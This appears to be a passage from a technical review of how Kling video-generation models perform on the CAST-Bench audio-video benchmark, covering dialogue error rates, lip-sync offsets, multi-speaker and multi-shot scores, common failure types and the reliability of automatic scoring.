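On single shots, the Kling models had an average word error rate of about 25%, three times that of Seedance 2.5. This is surprising, since Kling was among the most accurate models for English and Chinese speech in *MultiRef-Compass*.

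The choice of languages may explain much of the difference. In *CAST-Bench*, 14 of the 100 speech prompts have dialogue in Russian, French, German or Arabic, none of which Kling 3.0 supports. If the model translated these lines into English, as Kling says it does, nearly every word would count as an error and the clips would score about 0. If such clips also made up 14% of the single-shot dialogue, Video 3.0's average on the rest would be 0.756 / 0.86 ≈ 0.88, and Omni's would be 0.86. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.88 on the full set.

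The researchers don't publish scores by language, so this is only an estimate. On scenes with cuts, the same correction raises Omni from 0.53 to 0.61, still well below Seedance 2.5. But a user with an English or Chinese script can probably expect fewer wrong words than the table suggests.

Omni did better than Video 3.0 on all four metrics in multi-shot clips, which makes it the safer choice for a conversation with cuts, though the evidence is fairly weak. Every single-shot average for speaker match is a multiple of 0.02, which is consistent with averaging 50 whole-number scores. Three runs of 50 prompts should give 150 scores, and the researchers don't explain how they combined the runs. If scores typically vary by about 2 points from clip to clip, an average of 50 scores has a standard error of 2 / √50 ≈ 0.28, so a gap of 0.44 between the Kling models could be chance.

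### What the lip offsets mean

Omni's single-shot offset is about 74 milliseconds and Video 3.0's is about 113. According to the ITU's *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), a standard for television, viewers on average notice sound that is 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late, and find it unacceptable at 90 milliseconds early or 185 late. Late sound bothers us less, perhaps because distant sounds always reach us after the light does.

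*CAST-Bench* doesn't account for whether the sound or the picture comes first. A typical line from Video 3.0 is out of sync by 113 milliseconds, which would be unacceptable if the sound came first but unnoticeable if the picture did. Veo 3.1's offset of 33 milliseconds would be acceptable in either case.

For several shots, the offsets in the table are 240 to 300 milliseconds, which would look terrible whether the sound was early or late. However, much of this may be measurement error. Stephen and colleagues found that SyncNet is reliable when it averages over a whole clip but not over short stretches. Even on footage with correct timing, 35% of its estimates from single short windows were wrong by five frames or more. In a ten-second clip with five shots, each shot averages two seconds, and the speaker may be silent for part of that.

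Taking absolute values makes this worse. If SyncNet estimates +7 frames for one shot and −7 for another, the errors don't cancel, and the average offset is 7. A program that guessed at random between −15 and +15 frames would average 7.7. *CAST-Bench* doesn't give the range of offsets it searched, so 7.7 may not be the right comparison, but MiniMax H3's jump from 1.2 frames to 7.3 is unlikely to be a real loss of sync.

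Lip sync is even harder to measure when several faces are on screen. *MultiRef-Compass* found that lip-sync scores became less stable in more complex scenes. *CineDub* (2026), a study of automatic dubbing, replaced SyncNet with another program for conversations because face detection failed too often. Therefore, only the single-shot offsets in *CAST-Bench* are worth comparing.

### The effect of a second speaker and of cuts

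The researchers also compared scenes with one speaker to scenes with more than one, using only the speech prompts. The scores below combine the eight sound metrics, including the four for speech, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | One speaker, single shot | More speakers, single shot | One speaker, several shots | More speakers, several shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling Video 3.0 | 66.10 | 65.43 | 53.95 | 52.46 |
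| Kling Video 3.0 Omni | 71.10 | 68.00 | 58.88 | 55.94 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 76.66 | 71.73 | 64.80 | 64.63 |
| MiniMax H3 | 80.19 | 77.78 | 67.03 | 63.76 |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.23 | 70.55 | 54.61 | 50.39 |
| Average of nine models | 74.79 | 70.92 | 59.04 | 56.16 |

Video 3.0 lost only 0.67 points when a single shot had more than one speaker, compared with an average loss of 3.87. Only Seedance 2.0 lost less. This is weak evidence for Kling's claim that the model matches lines to characters well, because Video 3.0 started from the lowest one-speaker score of the nine. A clip that has already failed because the model spoke English instead of French can't score much lower with a second speaker. With more than one speaker, Video 3.0 was still second from last, just ahead of Wan 2.7.

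Omni lost 3.10 points, close to the average, but still did better than Video 3.0 in both cases. The results don't separate two speakers from three or more, so they can't confirm or refute Kling's claim about larger groups.

Cuts lowered the Kling models' scores much more than extra speakers did, by around 12 points for each model. The average drop was about 15 points, and Veo 3.1 lost 20 or more. Part of the Kling drop probably comes from the unreliable lip offset metric. If Omni's offsets for these prompts were the same as in the full test, that metric would account for about 5 of the 12 points.

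The overall score for Video 3.0 falls from 68.7 with one shot to 53.4 with nine, and the largest drop is between one shot and two. The prompts with several shots describe different scenes from the single-shot prompts, and 43 of them request seven, eight or nine shots, which is above Kling's limit of six.

### What goes wrong in dialogue

CAST-Bench describes six kinds of failure that recur across the models. Three concern the picture: faulty on-screen text, a style that changes between shots, and incoherent action scenes. The other three matter for dialogue.

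The first is simultaneous speech. When a prompt has two people talking at once, models usually make them take turns, leave out one of the lines, or have both mouths form the same words. A filmmaker could generate each person in a separate close-up and overlap the two voices when editing.

Models also cut off long lines instead of speaking faster, and they fill the time after short lines with unrequested speech. *AVGen-Bench* likewise found that even capable models skip words or end sentences early when the dialogue is long or complex.

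Some of the prompts make this almost inevitable. In one example from *CAST-Bench*, an executive slams his fist on the table and delivers a 23-word complaint about the quarter's results, ending with "I want answers by noon or heads will roll." The speech takes about nine seconds at an ordinary pace, but it belongs to the first of three shots in a ten-second clip. Kling users can avoid the problem more easily than the researchers could, because they can choose the length of the clip. They can make it longer so that the executive has time to finish, or shorter so that there is less silence for invented speech after "I love summer."

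Background sound is the third weakness. When people talk, the ambience is often too quiet, drowned out by the dialogue or missing, so the faint hum of the family's air conditioner could be lost. *AVGen-Bench* similarly found that the best models leave out sounds when the prompt has music, footsteps and speech at the same time.

On single shots, the Kling models were about as good as two competitors at producing requested sounds of all kinds. Omni scored 0.62 and Video 3.0 scored 0.63, compared with 0.65 for Seedance 2.5 and 0.60 for MiniMax H3. With several shots, the Kling models fell to 0.43 and 0.39, while the other two both scored 0.61. A user who needs continuous rain or traffic across cuts may find it easier to add the sound afterwards.

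*CAST-Bench* gives examples of these failures but no rates, so it's unclear how often each one occurs in Kling. In *MTAVG-Bench*, which focuses on scenes with several speakers, lip-sync errors were the most common, followed by turn-taking problems and then lines spoken in the wrong voice or by the wrong character.

### Why the Kling models got Chinese prompts

The Kling models received the prompts in Chinese because the English versions exceeded Kling's input limit. The other ten models received them in English. This may not have put Kling at a disadvantage, since its developers are Chinese and it may follow Chinese descriptions at least as well as English ones.

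The scoring is more of a concern because the judge checks speaker match against the original English prompt. If the Chinese prompt left out that a speaker was elderly or wore a white shirt, Kling could lose points for a detail missing from its prompt.

The dialogue itself probably stayed in its original language. English accounts for 40 of the 100 speech prompts. If the researchers had translated those lines into Chinese, nearly all of them would have scored 0 for line correctness, and Kling could hardly have averaged 0.74 or more. For these prompts, the model probably had to follow Chinese directions while its characters spoke English, a combination that a typical English-speaking user is unlikely to try.

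### Whether people agree with the scores

Software produced all the scores in the rankings. To check them, the researchers had three people rate 50 clips from each model. The Spearman correlation between the people's overall scores and the software's was 0.83 for single-shot clips and 0.78 for multi-shot clips.

Speaker match did even better, at 0.87, which is encouraging because it is the metric most likely to catch the father saying the boy's line. But the figure pools clips from all the models, and ranking a good Seedance clip above a bad Ovi clip is easier than choosing between two decent Kling clips. The paper explains how to measure agreement among the three raters but doesn't report the result.

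There is no such figure for line correctness or either lip-sync metric. Its absence matters least for line correctness, because the recognition software is accurate on clear speech. *Emilia2* (2026) lists published error rates of 3.35% for English and 2.41% for Chinese, far too low to explain Kling's 25%.

A correct accent earns no points on any of the 18 metrics, and a strong one could even lower the score for line correctness, since the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports an error rate of about 16% for dialogue in accented English.

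The test is also too small to judge most of Kling's languages. English and Chinese make up 79 of the 100 speech prompts. Japanese has four, Spanish two and Korean one.
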